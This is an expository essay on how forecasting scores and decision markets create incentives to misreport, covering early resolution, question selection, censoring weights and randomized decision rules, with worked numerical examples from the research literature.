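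Even if every question resolves eventually, forecasters can still be tempted to overstate the probability of an outcome that would resolve a question early, because people like to be paid sooner. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, use the example of a best-of-three match in which Alice has already won the first game. If she wins the second, the match ends and the forecaster is paid at once, but she can lose the match only in the third game. A forecaster who prefers earlier payment will therefore give extra weight to the case where Alice wins, just as if that case were more likely to resolve. If each game is a coin flip, Alice has a 75% chance of winning the match, but a forecaster who values a payment after the second game 10% more than one after the third does best by reporting about 76%.

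Longer delays have larger effects. If a forecaster on one of the five-year questions above discounts payments by 10% a year and is paid at the end of the year in which the question resolves, the score for a yes is worth about 1.22 times as much, on average, as the same score for a no, and the best report rises from 30% to 34%. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in Metaculus tournament data that forecasters respond to this incentive. If so, published forecasts of such events probably overstate the chance that they will happen early. An analyst can drop some questions afterwards to remove the bias that Lehmann measured, but the exaggeration is harder to remove because it is already in the forecasts.

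### Which questions people write and which they throw away

Selection can begin before anyone makes a forecast. Researchers who test language models on forecasting often avoid waiting for future events by asking a model about events that took place after its training data end. Some generate the questions from news articles, which mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues quote a question from one such dataset about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a particular street in Detroit in early November 2024. They estimate, subjectively, that over 90% of the questions in the dataset were, like this one, too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand.

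A forecaster who knows where the questions come from can do well by answering yes to anything oddly specific. To measure how far such shortcuts go, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on the questions alone, without any news to consult. They balanced the yeses and noes so that always giving the same answer would score 50%. The model got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right. On questions from Metaculus it managed 55%, and on questions from Manifold, another forecasting site, 59%. The small model can't have known much about late 2024, so it must have been picking up on how the questions were written. (A forecasting model trained on such questions would learn the same habit.)

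Early resolution affects these tests too. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known benchmark, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early. One was "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" A model can infer that the answer is yes from the fact that the answer is already known, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2036.

Administrators annul questions that turn out to be ambiguous or impossible to check. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%, and estimate about 4% for 1,499 questions that their own AI system wrote. Annulment doesn't weaken the incentive to forecast honestly if it is unrelated to the answer. In the worst case, all the annulled questions would have had the same answer. Suppose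 30% of all questions would resolve yes and administrators annul 8%. Among the remaining questions, the share of yeses would be 32.6% if all the annulled ones would have been noes, and 23.9% if they would all have been yeses. So on average the distortion is limited to a few percentage points, though it could be much larger for a particular kind of question.

Questions whose answer is no may go unresolved more often, because a yes usually leaves a document or news story behind, while a no may require a search through everything that might have contained one. This isn't a problem for a major event such as an American attack on Greenland, which everyone would have heard about. Bosse and colleagues contrast that with a question about whether the US Treasury's sanctions office would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list under certain orders. For that question, a search that finds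 nothing is only weak evidence of a no. Another of their hard cases was whether the EU or Italy would publish a tender for an extension to an undersea cable.

A careful administrator would annul such a question if the evidence were too thin, which would remove some noes and push forecasts up. A hasty one treats a lack of evidence as a no, which pushes forecasts down. The AI agents that Bosse and colleagues used tended to do this, and they got the sanctions question wrong. If the administrator records one yes in ten as a no, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 does best to report 0.27. It's hard to say which mistake is more common, and a site could easily make both.

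### Scoring only when the date has passed

The simplest way to correct for early resolution is to set a scoring date for each question in advance and leave out every question whose date hasn't arrived, even if its answer is known. Lehmann recommends this, and Metaculus makes an adjustment of this kind in its public track record. Whether a question's date has passed doesn't depend on its answer, so the remaining questions satisfy the independence condition that resolution by lot relies on. A question that resolved early can be included once its scoring date has passed.

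Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, arrive at the same rule from a commercial problem. KKBox, a music streaming service, wants to predict whether a customer will still subscribe a given number of days after joining, and the records stop on 29 January 2017. If a customer joined 100 days before that date and quit after 20, we know they had left by day 200. But we could never have learned that someone who joined on the same day was still subscribed on day 200. The "administrative Brier score" therefore leaves both customers out of the 200-day evaluation.

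The rule works only if somebody sets the dates before the answers start to come in, and records yeses and noes equally well when the dates arrive. For obscure events, the organizer could have the question default to no unless a named source has reported the event by a certain day. Every question then resolves, but forecasters are predicting what that source will report, much as Gooen's forecasters predict a reviewer's rating instead of a paper's quality.

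The main drawback is the wait. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in California over the next 30 years. In 2019 a series of earthquakes of magnitude up to 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the Survey had put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 at less than 10%. Lehmann still sees no fair way to score the 30-year probabilities before 2038. If the Survey had published a probability for each year, anyone could score the years that have already passed. In the example of the 1,000 five-year questions, forecasters would have given the first year a probability of 6%, and at the end of that year the organizer could have compared it with 60 yeses and 940 noes.

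Fixed dates can also deal with impatience if the organizer holds all payments until the deadline, so that the rewards for a yes and a no arrive on the same day. But a score that arrives in ten years gives people little reason to work on the forecast now.

### Dividing by the chance of resolution

An organizer who knows w(1) and w(0) doesn't need to discard anything. Inverse-probability weighting pays S(p, y)/w(y) when a question resolves with answer y. The chances of resolution cancel as before, so the forecaster's expected payment is S(p, q). In the example with a belief of 0.3, each resolved no counts double and the best report goes back to 0.3. The weights are needed here to make honest reporting optimal, whereas they only restore the stakes when a lottery chooses the questions.

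Wrong weights leave some of the bias in place. If the organizer thinks that 80% of noes resolve when only 50% do, each no gets a weight of 1.25 instead of 2, and the best report is 0.41. If one of the answers never resolves, its weight is undefined, because the organizer would have to divide by zero. Before 2030, a "by 2030" question can resolve yes but not no, so weighting can't correct the bias from scoring early yeses.

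Medical statisticians have used such weights for decades. They call a patient's record *censored* if the study loses track of the patient before the event of interest. Suppose 100 patients enter a two-year study, and 20 die in the first year. Half of the remaining 80 then move away, for reasons unrelated to their health. Of the 40 who stay, 8 die in the second year and 32 survive. Among the 60 patients with known outcomes, 28 died, which is 47%. But since half the patients left after the first year, each one who stayed should count double. That gives 20 + 16 = 36 deaths and 64 survivors, so the two-year risk is 36%. A weighted Brier score uses the same weights, so an honest forecast of 36% has the best expected score.

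The answer comes out right even though the patients who moved away contribute nothing directly, provided that their departures are unrelated to their prospects, given what the forecaster knows, and that some patients remain to the end. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for a whole family of scores. It also shows that if nobody is followed for more than two years, no score can distinguish two forecasts that agree up to that point and differ afterwards, because both imply the same observable data. A five-year risk would then have to come from extrapolation.

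The weights get less reliable before that limit. Near the end of a study only a few patients remain, and each may stand for dozens of others. Kvamme and Borgan cap the weights, for example at 100, which makes the score less erratic but adds some bias. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, find that the weighted Brier score can become improper when some people are still event-free at the end of the study. It then gives better scores to forecasts that understate survival, especially at late dates and with heavy censoring. When the score is averaged over time, they suggest stopping at about the 80th percentile of follow-up.

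Choosing the wrong score can change which model ranks higher, as it did on the KKBox data. Kvamme and Borgan compared a standard survival model with a cruder one that ignored censored customers and so overestimated how many would leave. With the most common weights, which assume that every customer has the same chance of being censored, the cruder model scored better at long horizons. The administrative score ranked the survival model higher. In a simulation where a customer's characteristics revealed exactly when the records would stop, the cruder model even got a better weighted score than the true probabilities.

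If each forecaster's own model fills in the missing weights, forecasters can change the weights by changing their forecasts, which gives them an incentive other than accuracy. Jonkers and colleagues tested scores of this type on five candidate forecasts, one of which was the truth. In one of their four set-ups, several of these scores ranked the truth last. Scores that used the same fixed weights for everyone ranked it first in all four.

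### Why resolved questions can't supply the weights

An organizer who doesn't know w(1) and w(0) might hope to estimate them from past questions. Suppose that of 1,000 similar questions, 300 resolved yes, 350 resolved no, and 350 remain unresolved. Here are three explanations.

| Explanation | True yeses | Share of yeses that resolve | True noes | Share of noes that resolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
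| Noes are hard to document | 300 | 100% | 700 | 50% |
| Resolution is by lot | about 462 | 65% | about 538 | 65% |
| Yeses are hard to document | 650 | 46% | 350 | 100% |

All three produce the same counts. The true rate of yeses could be anywhere from 30% to 65%, and collecting a million questions instead of a thousand would measure the same three proportions more precisely without narrowing that range. Sorting the questions by topic doesn't settle the rate either, since the same ambiguity can exist within each topic. Jonkers and colleagues reach the equivalent conclusion for patients, that if a hidden factor affects both the event and the censoring, the size of the distortion generally can't be determined from the observed data.

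The missing information has to come from outside, and one way to get it is to investigate some of the unresolved questions. Suppose the organizer picks 35 of the 350 at random and pays for a thorough investigation of each. If noes are hard to document, all 35 will turn out to be noes. If yeses are hard to document, all 35 will be yeses. If the questions that originally resolved were chosen at random, about 16 of the 35 will be yeses.

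The organizer can also build this into the payments from the start by promising to investigate a random tenth of the questions that remain unresolved and to multiply their scores by ten. A question with answer y then resolves by itself with probability w(y) and pays S(p, y). Otherwise, it has a one-in-ten chance of paying 10 · S(p, y). The expected payment is S(p, y) either way, so honest reporting is optimal again and nobody needs to know w(1) or w(0). This requires the investigators to find an answer for every question they draw. If they give up more often when the answer is no, forecasters again have an incentive to misreport, and each answer the investigators do find counts ten times.

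## Why a forecast that decides what gets tested can reward lying

Suppose an organizer sees little point in checking very confident forecasts, so they check a question only one time in ten if the forecaster reports 0.95. They always check after any other report, and unchecked questions score zero. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 and says so has an expected Brier score of −0.21. Reporting 0.95 would have an expected score of about −0.63 if the organizer always checked, but with a one-in-ten chance of a check it is about −0.063, so the forecaster does best by reporting a number they think is badly wrong.

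The lie pays because an unchecked forecast scores zero, the highest possible Brier score, and so does as well as a perfect one. If the organizer adds 1 to the score of every question it checks, the honest report of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.79, while the false report of 0.95 has an expected score of only about 0.04. But this gives someone who really believes 0.95 a reason to lie. Their honest report earns about 0.95 when checked but only 0.095 on average, because most such reports go unchecked, while a report of 0.94 is always checked and earns about 0.95. No constant makes everyone honest, because any constant above about 0.05 gives people who believe 0.95 a reason to report something else, and any constant below about 0.23 leaves some forecasters with middling beliefs better off reporting 0.95.

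Such constants make no difference when a lottery picks the questions, but here forecasters can change their chance of receiving them. If a report p has a chance π(p) of a check, and an unchecked question pays c, the expected payment is

π(p) · S(p, q) + (1 − π(p)) · c.

Suppose π(p) and the score both change smoothly with p. S(p, q) peaks at the honest report, so a small change in p hardly affects it there. The slope of the whole expression at p = q is then π′(q) · (S(q, q) − c), where π′(q) is the rate at which the chance of a check rises with the report. The slope is zero only if the chance of a check is flat at q or the honest forecaster expects a score of exactly c from a check. Forecasters who expect less than c from an honest check shift their reports towards numbers that the organizer checks less often, and those who expect more than c do the opposite.

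An organizer who spends the budget on the most doubtful questions creates this incentive at almost every belief. Suppose the chance of a check is 4p(1 − p), which is 100% at a report of 0.5, 64% at 0.2 and zero at 0 or 1. If checked questions get the plain Brier score and unchecked ones get zero, every forecaster does best to report 0 or 1, and the organizer ends up checking nothing. If the organizer adds 1 to each checked score, a forecaster who believes 0.3 does best to report about 0.45. Dividing each checked score by its chance of a check would make honest reports best again, but only if every possible report leaves some chance of a check.

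### Markets that advise a choice

When someone must choose among several actions, a forecaster can influence which forecast gets a score. The best-known design with this feature came from the economist Robin Hanson, who also invented market scoring rules. In *Policy Markets*, posted in April 1996, he proposed bets on whether the United States would go to war, "called off if Clinton is not elected". A parallel set of bets would be called off if Clinton won. Voters could compare the two prices to see whether bettors expected war to be more or less likely under Clinton.

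Hanson (1999) applied the idea to gun control and crime in a talk titled *Decision Markets*. Traders can build a called-off bet out of simple assets. Suppose a "gun control" asset, which pays $1 if gun control passes, trades at 40 cents, and a "gun control and less crime" asset, which pays $1 only if gun control passes *and* crime falls, trades at 24 cents. Dividing 24 by 40 gives 0.6, the market's probability that crime will fall if gun control passes. A trader who thinks this is too low splits $60 into 60 "gun control" assets and 60 "no gun control" assets, then swaps the "gun control" assets for 100 "gun control and less crime" assets. If gun control passes, the trader gets $100 if crime falls and nothing otherwise. If gun control fails, the "no gun control" assets return the original $60.

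Hanson's other examples included dismissing a chief executive, with the company's share price as the outcome. He later called the idea "futarchy" when applied to government. In *My Best Idea*, Hanson (2026) writes that it was hard to find organizations willing to test it, but some trials have begun in the last few years.

Cancelling the bets on options that aren't chosen can cause harm because the design is meant to let prices influence the choice. It would be harmless if the decision maker ignored the prices and chose at random.

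### The solar and wind example

Chen and colleagues describe a case in which a trader profits by misleading the decision maker. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever is more likely to make a profit according to the market. It runs a market scoring rule for each and voids the one for the source it doesn't choose. The market's current forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3.

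If the trader reports honestly, solar's price falls to 1/3 and the company picks wind. The company then voids the solar market, so the trader earns nothing for the correction that stopped the company from making the worse investment. The trader also earns nothing in the wind market because they didn't change that forecast.

Suppose instead that the trader lowers solar to 1/3 and also reports that wind has no chance of making a profit. The company then invests in solar. Chen and colleagues use a quadratic score, which for two outcomes is twice the Brier score plus one. The trader receives the score of their own solar report minus the score of the previous one:

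| | Solar makes a profit | Solar makes a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's probability | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Score of the new report, 1/3 | 1/9 | 7/9 |
| Score of the old report, 2/3 | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Payment to the trader | −2/3 | +2/3 |

The expected payment is 1/3 × (−2/3) + 2/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. The trader loses nothing by lying about wind, because nobody will find out how wind would have done. By the trader's own beliefs, the company has given up a 40% chance of profit for a 33% chance.

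The trader doesn't need such a drastic lie. Reporting 0.32 for wind would also lead the company to choose solar and earn the trader the same 2/9. Or the trader could leave wind's price unchanged and lower solar's only to 0.41, just above wind's. The company would still choose solar, and the trader would expect to earn about 0.21. That report moves solar's price most of the way towards the trader's belief without making the company switch to wind.

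These lies carry different risks if somebody else might trade afterwards. A trader who set wind to zero expects to lose 0.32 if a later trader restores wind's price and the company chooses wind. In the same case, a trader who reported 0.32 for wind would expect to lose only about 0.013, and a trader who never touched wind's price would lose nothing.

### Why no score can fix a deterministic choice

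A decision rule turns the final forecasts into a probability of taking each action, and a deterministic rule always gives a single action probability 1. The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no strictly proper score exists for any deterministic decision rule. A company that always chooses the action with the best forecast therefore can't find a strictly proper score to use.

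The proof needs only one expert and two possible reports. Suppose the company picks whichever source has the higher forecast. Report X gives wind 0.6 and solar 0.2, and report Y gives wind 0.6 and solar 0.5, so the company tests only wind after either report. The expert's belief about wind is the same whether the expert believes X or Y. The expected payment from submitting X is therefore the same under both beliefs, and so is the expected payment from submitting Y. A strictly proper score would have to make the expected payment higher for X than for Y if the expert believes X, and higher for Y than for X if the expert believes Y. No score can do both, even if it depends on the solar forecast.

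Every deterministic rule allows such a pair of reports. If solar and wind each have three possible probabilities, there are nine possible reports. If no two reports that lead to solar gave solar the same probability, at most three reports could lead to solar. The same reasoning applies to wind. That accounts for only six of the nine reports, so at least two must lead to the same choice and give that choice the same probability.

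*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) extends the result to some rules that involve chance. There is still no strictly proper score if the rule sometimes excludes an action and an expert could change the forecast for that action without changing any action's chance of being picked. This applies, for example, to a company that ranks ten options and tosses a coin between the top two.

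The proof shows only that the expert has no strict reason to be honest about a rejected action. That might not bother the company, and some scores at least get a lone expert to identify the best action. With an ordinary proper score, though, the expert can have a positive reason to recommend a worse one. Suppose the score is 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability the expert gave to the actual outcome, and the expert believes that one action has a 50% chance of success and another 25%. If the expert reports both honestly, the company picks the better action and the expert's expected score is about 0.70. If the expert instead claims that the better action has only a 10% chance and truthfully reports 25% for the other, the company picks the worse action and the expert's expected score is 0.756.

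The expert gains because an action with a 25% chance of success will probably fail, which makes its result easier to forecast well than a coin toss. The Brier rule creates the same incentive to lie, since the expected score is −0.25 for the better action and about −0.19 for the worse. Adding a constant to every score wouldn't help, because the company always tests exactly one action and the expert would receive the constant either way.

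### Why markets are harder than a single expert

Each trader's score has the old report's score subtracted from it. Traders can't affect the subtracted score in an ordinary prediction market, but in a decision market they can change which action the company takes, and that determines which old report's score is subtracted. A scoring rule that would make a lone expert want the best action chosen can therefore fail when a market uses it.

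Othman and Sandholm's example, as Chen and Kash present it, has two actions, A and B, with market forecasts of 0.8 and 0.3. The company will take the action with the higher final forecast. A trader agrees about A but thinks B's chance of success is 0.75. An honest report raises B to 0.75, the company takes A, and the trader gets nothing. If the trader exaggerates and reports 0.81 for B, the company takes B instead. Under Brier scoring, correcting B's price all the way to 0.75 would be worth 0.45² = 0.2025, and overshooting by 0.06 costs 0.0036, so the trader expects a profit of about 0.20. (Chen and Kash print about 0.15, but the score they specify also gives 0.20.)

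In general, suppose A's price is already correct at m, and the trader believes that B's chance is q while B's price is p. Raising B's price to just above m earns an expected (q − p)² − (m − q)². This is positive when q is closer to m than to p, so the manipulation is profitable only if B, the worse action, is nearly as good as A and its price is far too low. The trader must also have some chance of settling the decision. If A's price is wrong too, exaggerating B must earn more than honestly correcting A's price.

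Othman and Sandholm showed that changing the score can't remove the incentive to lie when a company always takes the action with the highest forecast. Under the usual strictly proper rules, as the trader's belief about B gets closer to A's price, the loss from overshooting shrinks towards zero but the gain from correcting B's bad price doesn't, so the gain eventually exceeds the loss. A well-chosen score can still make the profitable lies rarer or smaller.

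In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give a hiring example that falls outside these conditions, but a trader can still profit from a different lie. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader thinks the correct figures are 70% and 80%. Raising A to 81% would get A hired, but the 11-point overshoot would lose slightly more in expected score than the 10-point correction gains. The trader does better by understating B's chance. If the trader puts A at 70% and B at 69%, the manager hires A and the trader expects a Brier profit of 0.01.

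Lowering the better candidate's price is riskier than raising the worse one's. If a later trader corrects B's price and the manager hires B, the trader who lowered it expects to lose 0.0121. This lie is therefore worthwhile only if the trader thinks the manager is more than about 55% likely to hire A. Chen and Kash call the exaggeration in the 0.8 and 0.3 example "safe" because the trader has not changed the price of the better action. If the company takes that action, the trader's payment is zero, and if it takes the other one, the expected payment is positive.

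### Will later traders correct the lie?

The next trader may have no incentive to fix a false price. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the market now stands at 0.8 for A and 0.81 for B. Suppose a newcomer also believes 0.8 and 0.75. If they lower B to 0.75, the company takes A, which voids their trade on B, so they earn nothing. Chen and Kash conclude that the market may get stuck at the wrong prices. But if the newcomer also lowers A to 0.74, the company still takes B, and they expect to earn 0.0036. B's price is then right, but A's is wrong and the company takes the worse action.

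Disagreement can make prices move again. A newcomer whose estimates are 0.79 and 0.74 thinks both prices are too high, and can expect to profit by correcting the price for the action they expect the company to take. This makes the wrong prices less stable, but it doesn't guarantee a good decision.

Confidence in the market would help more. If every trader believes that the final prices will match their own beliefs whatever they report now, they see the company's choice as fixed. The earlier report they will be compared with is fixed too, so an ordinary proper score is enough to make them honest, as Chen and Kash point out. In the solar example, such a trader would expect the company to build wind whatever they said, and so would see no profit in lying about it. But a trader who arrives just before the close can see that nobody is left to correct the price. If other traders foresee what the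 last one will do, they have less reason for confidence too.

Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem by itself. Chen and Kash consider a company that chooses between two actions, each with probability proportional to its forecast chance of success, and scores forecasts with a rule that is strictly proper for a lone expert. Suppose the market's forecasts are 0.8 and 0.7, and a trader believes both are correct. Ideally the trader would leave them unchanged, but the trader's best strategy is to report 0.75 for both, with an expected profit of 0.005.

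The trader profits by lowering the expected score of the old report, which they have to beat. Under this scoring rule, the old report scores higher when the company's action succeeds, whichever action that is. By making the two forecasts equal, the trader shifts some probability to the worse action and lowers the overall chance of success from about 75.3% to 75%. The expected score of the trader's own report falls slightly, but the old report's falls by more. Once the prices reach 0.75 and 0.75, the next trader with the same beliefs has no reason to change them, so the company can no longer tell which action is better. For randomization to make traders honest, the payments must also cancel the effect of a change in the company's choice on both the new and old scores.

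## Decision markets that give every action a chance

A company can make traders honest by leaving itself some chance of taking every action and dividing each payment by the chance it gave the action it took. Chen and colleagues proved this in 2011. They also proved that if any set of final forecasts would lead the company to rule out an action, no payment scheme can give traders a strict incentive to report all their beliefs. A decision rule that never rules out an action has *full support*.

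### Dividing by the chance of the action

Suppose a trader changes the market's forecast for each action a from rₐ to pₐ, and believes that the action's true chance of success is qₐ. When the market closes, the company's decision rule turns the final forecasts into a probability πₐ for each action, and the company draws one action at random with those probabilities. If it draws action a, it pays the trader

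[S(pₐ, outcome) − S(rₐ, outcome)] / πₐ.

This is inverse-probability weighting with actions in place of questions. The trader's expected payment, summed over all the actions, is

Σ πₐ · [S(pₐ, qₐ) − S(rₐ, qₐ)] / πₐ = Σ [S(pₐ, qₐ) − S(rₐ, qₐ)].

The right-hand side is the trader's expected total score from separate prediction markets, one for each action, that are all certain to resolve. It doesn't contain πₐ, so the trader gains nothing by steering the company's choice. Under a strictly proper score, the trader maximizes the sum only by reporting every qₐ honestly.

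The weight applies to the old report's score as well as the new one's. In the earlier example of a company that chose at random between actions with forecasts of 0.8 and 0.7, a trader who agreed with both forecasts could still profit by changing them to 0.75 and 0.75. With weighted Brier scores, that change has an expected loss of 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

Traders don't need to know πₐ, which may depend on later trades. The cancellation works for any final probabilities, provided that none of them is zero and that the draw is unrelated to how the actions would turn out. Chen and colleagues point out that the company doesn't have to choose a decision rule beforehand. It can pick its probabilities after seeing the final forecasts and weight the scores to match, as long as traders trust it to give every action a chance.

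### Solar and wind again

The energy company from the earlier example now has a 95% chance of building the source with the higher forecast and a 5% chance of building the other. When the last trader arrives, the market forecasts are a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3.

After an honest report, the company builds solar only 5% of the time, but it multiplies the solar payment by 20. The trader gains 13.33 if solar makes a loss and loses 13.33 if it makes a profit. The expected payment is 0.05 × (2/3 × 13.33 − 1/3 × 13.33) = 2/9.

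If the trader also claims that wind is hopeless, solar's chance rises to 95%. The solar correction is still worth 2/9, because the company now divides that payment by 0.95. In the 5% of cases where the company builds wind, the trader loses 25.6 if wind makes a profit and gains 6.4 if it doesn't. The lie about wind now has an expected loss of 0.05 × (0.4 × 25.6 − 0.6 × 6.4) = 0.32. That loss would be the same if the company split its choice 99 to 1 or 60 to 40.

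| Trader's report | Expected payment if the company always follows the forecasts | With a 95–5 split and weighted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: solar 1/3, wind 2/5 | 0 | 0.222 |
| Solar 1/3, wind 0 | 0.222 | −0.098 |
| Solar 1/3, wind 0.32 | 0.222 | 0.209 |
| Solar 0.41, wind 2/5 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

The subtle lies in the last two rows now earn less than honesty, but only by about 0.01.

### Why no action can have zero chance

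The proof of the other half of the theorem is short and similar to the earlier one for deterministic rules. Suppose that for some set of final forecasts the company never builds wind. Take two traders who both expect those final forecasts and give solar a one-third chance of profit. One gives wind a 20% chance and the other 60%.

Since the company won't build wind, any given report has the same expected payment for both traders, so the same reports are best for both. But under a strictly proper scheme, the first trader would maximize their expected payment only by reporting 0.2 for wind, and the second only by reporting 0.6. No scheme can do both, however its payments depend on the reports, the probabilities and the outcome.

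So a rule fails even if it chooses at random among most of the options and drops only those with a forecast below 1%. The proof doesn't rule out schemes that neither reward nor punish lying, such as a flat fee.

### The general form

Dividing an ordinary score by πₐ is the simplest scheme that works, but there are others. Write P for the whole table of reported probabilities, with one entry for each outcome o of each action a, and Q for the table of the trader's beliefs. Take any strictly convex function G of such tables, and write G′(P) for its table of slopes at P. (If G has a corner at P, any plane that touches the graph there without crossing it will do.) When the company takes action a and sees outcome o, the report P earns

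G(P) − G′(P)·P + G′ₐₒ(P) / πₐ.

The dot means multiplying matching entries of the two tables and adding the results. In a market, the trader receives this amount minus the same expression for the previous report.

The first two terms depend only on the report, so the company can pay them whichever action it takes. Only the last term depends on an outcome, so only it needs a weight. Its expected value is G′(P)·Q, so the whole expected score is G(P) + G′(P)·(Q − P). As with ordinary scoring rules, this is the height at Q of a flat surface that touches the convex graph of G at P, so the honest report P = Q is best.

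For yes-or-no outcomes and the Brier score, one version of the formula pays minus the sum of all the squared forecasts, plus (2pₐ − 1)/πₐ if the chosen action succeeds. The expected payment is the same as when the Brier score is divided by πₐ, but the possible payments are spread differently. Chen and colleagues show that every strictly proper decision market gives traders the same expected payments as some scheme of this general form.

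### What the randomness costs

The most obvious drawback is that the company sometimes takes an action it believes is worse. This hardly matters in the solar and wind case, where building solar 5% of the time lowers the overall chance of profit from 40% to about 39.7%. It matters much more if the worse option is a bridge that might collapse.

The company can make a bad action as unlikely as it wants, but doing so increases the payments. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) note in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* that this leads to highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses. The figures below are for the honest trader who corrects solar from 2/3 to 1/3.

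| Chance of building solar | Reduction in the company's chance of profit | Trader's expected payment | Most the trader can win or lose | Standard deviation of the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.33 points | 0.22 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 0.07 points | 0.22 | 66.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.007 points | 0.22 | 667 | 21 |

At 0.1% the company follows the forecasts almost all the time, but the trader must deposit 667 for an expected gain of 0.22 points. The company must also be able to pay out 667. Chen and colleagues prove that its worst-case loss has no upper limit if the decision rule lets some action's probability get arbitrarily close to zero. Even a rule with full support can do this. For example, a company might choose each action with a probability proportional to its forecast. A forecast of one in a million would then give that action a tiny probability and could lead to an enormous payment.

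A company with a fixed budget can use it to set a minimum probability for each action. Before weighting, the company owes its traders a total equal to the final forecast's score minus the opening one's, as in an ordinary market. For each action, Chen and colleagues divide the largest possible value of this total by the budget. The result is the lowest probability the company can give that action without risking a total payment above its budget. If the largest unweighted payment is 2 and the budget is 40, the minimum probability is 2/40 = 0.05. At that probability the weight is 20, so the largest possible payment is 40.

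The company then gives all the leftover probability to the action it likes best. This is the best it can do within its budget, because the traders' total expected payment doesn't depend on the probabilities. With a minimum of 5%, the favourite gets 95% if there are two actions and 55% if there are ten. With twenty, every action gets 5%, so the forecasts have no influence on the choice. With more than twenty, no rule fits the budget.

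A sensible opening forecast reduces the most the company can owe, so the same budget allows a smaller minimum probability for each action. Under the quadratic score used in the solar example, the company can owe 2 only if the opening forecast is completely certain and wrong. If every forecast opens at 0.5, the largest unweighted payment is 0.5, the minimum probability is 1.25%, and the favourite among ten actions gets almost 89%. If nobody has moved an action's forecast, the company owes nothing on it and the formula gives a minimum of zero. The company must still give that action a small chance so that the market keeps full support.

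### Decision markets with securities

Most prediction market users trade securities rather than submit probabilities for a score. In an ordinary market the two methods are equivalent, and the price of a $1 security serves as the forecast. Securities for a decision market are harder to design because their payments have to depend on πₐ, which nobody knows until trading ends.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, vary the payout with πₐ, the probability that the company takes action a. A security for a given action and outcome pays 1/πₐ if the company takes that action and that outcome follows, and nothing otherwise. Buyers don't get their money back if the company takes a different action. A trader who gives the outcome a probability of q if the action is taken expects πₐ · q · (1/πₐ) = q from each security, so the security is worth buying whenever its price is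 below q.

In the solar case, the trader who thinks solar will probably lose money buys 1.33 "solar makes a loss" securities for 0.67 in total, which pushes their price from 1/3 to 2/3. If the company then has a 5% chance of building solar, each security pays 20 when solar is built and makes a loss. That happens one time in thirty and leaves the trader with a profit of 26. Otherwise the trader loses the 0.67. The expected profit is 2/9, as before. The purchase price corresponds to the part of the payment in the general form that doesn't depend on the outcome.

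Traders can never lose more than they paid, so they don't have to deposit 13.33 and nobody has to chase them for debts. In exchange, the company takes on more risk. A trader can spend $100 on equal numbers of "solar makes a profit" and "solar makes a loss" securities, which leaves the prices unchanged but amounts to a lottery ticket. If the company has a 5% chance of building solar and does so, the ticket pays $2,000. The company can't know in advance how many of these tickets people will buy, so no deposit is certain to cover its losses.

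Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that insurers could take the other side of such tickets, and might charge a fee. Alternatively, traders could make all their forecasts by selling securities to the company. The company would then know its largest possible loss from the start, but traders could again owe money.

### Will the company go through with it?

A manager who runs a decision market to choose between two software developers must be willing to hire the slower one if the random draw selects that developer. Chen and colleagues call this commitment "simply not credible" and think decision markets will probably need a more believable design before anyone can use them in practice. Once the forecasts are in, the manager has a strong reason to ignore an unlucky draw, because hiring the slower developer brings no benefit except a reputation for keeping promises.

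Traders can gain by misreporting even if they aren't sure that the company will cheat. Suppose they think the company will accept the draw only half the time when it picks the less favoured energy source. Honestly correcting solar is then worth only 0.11, because the company will build solar 2.5% of the time but still use a weight of 20. A trader who also reports 0.32 for wind makes solar the favourite and expects about 0.22, twice as much as from honest reporting. A public lottery and a binding contract would help, but few firms would sign a contract that might force them to make a bad investment.

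Committing to a random choice is much easier when the actions are tests, because the worst result is a test that would have been somewhat more useful elsewhere. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, used a decision market to choose which of 41 published online experiments to repeat. They announced in advance that they would repeat the 12 with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two of the remaining 17 at random. Each study in the middle group therefore had a 2/17 chance of being repeated, and the organizers multiplied the payoffs on those studies by 8.5 to compensate.

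The 162 social scientists made 4,412 trades. Ten of the 12 studies with the highest prices replicated, compared with four of the 12 with the lowest. Neither of the two studies picked at random replicated. The correlation between price and outcome was about 0.5, which Holzmeister and colleagues treat as suggestive evidence by the strict standard they had set in advance. A simple survey of the same people predicted the outcomes almost as well. The experiment had no comparison market without random picks, so we can't tell how much the weighting helped to keep traders honest.

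*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) compares the two designs using simulated traders. In each round there were two urns, each either mostly red or mostly blue, and the decision maker wanted to pick a mostly red one. Several learning programs received different clues about the urns and took turns updating the forecasts, each adjusting its behaviour to increase its own score. When every urn had some chance of being picked and the scores were weighted correctly, the programs quickly learned to report accurately, and together they learned as efficiently as a single program with all the clues. When the decision maker always picked the urn the forecasts favoured, the programs began to manipulate the forecasts, although the decisions were often surprisingly good.

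### Traders who remain tempted

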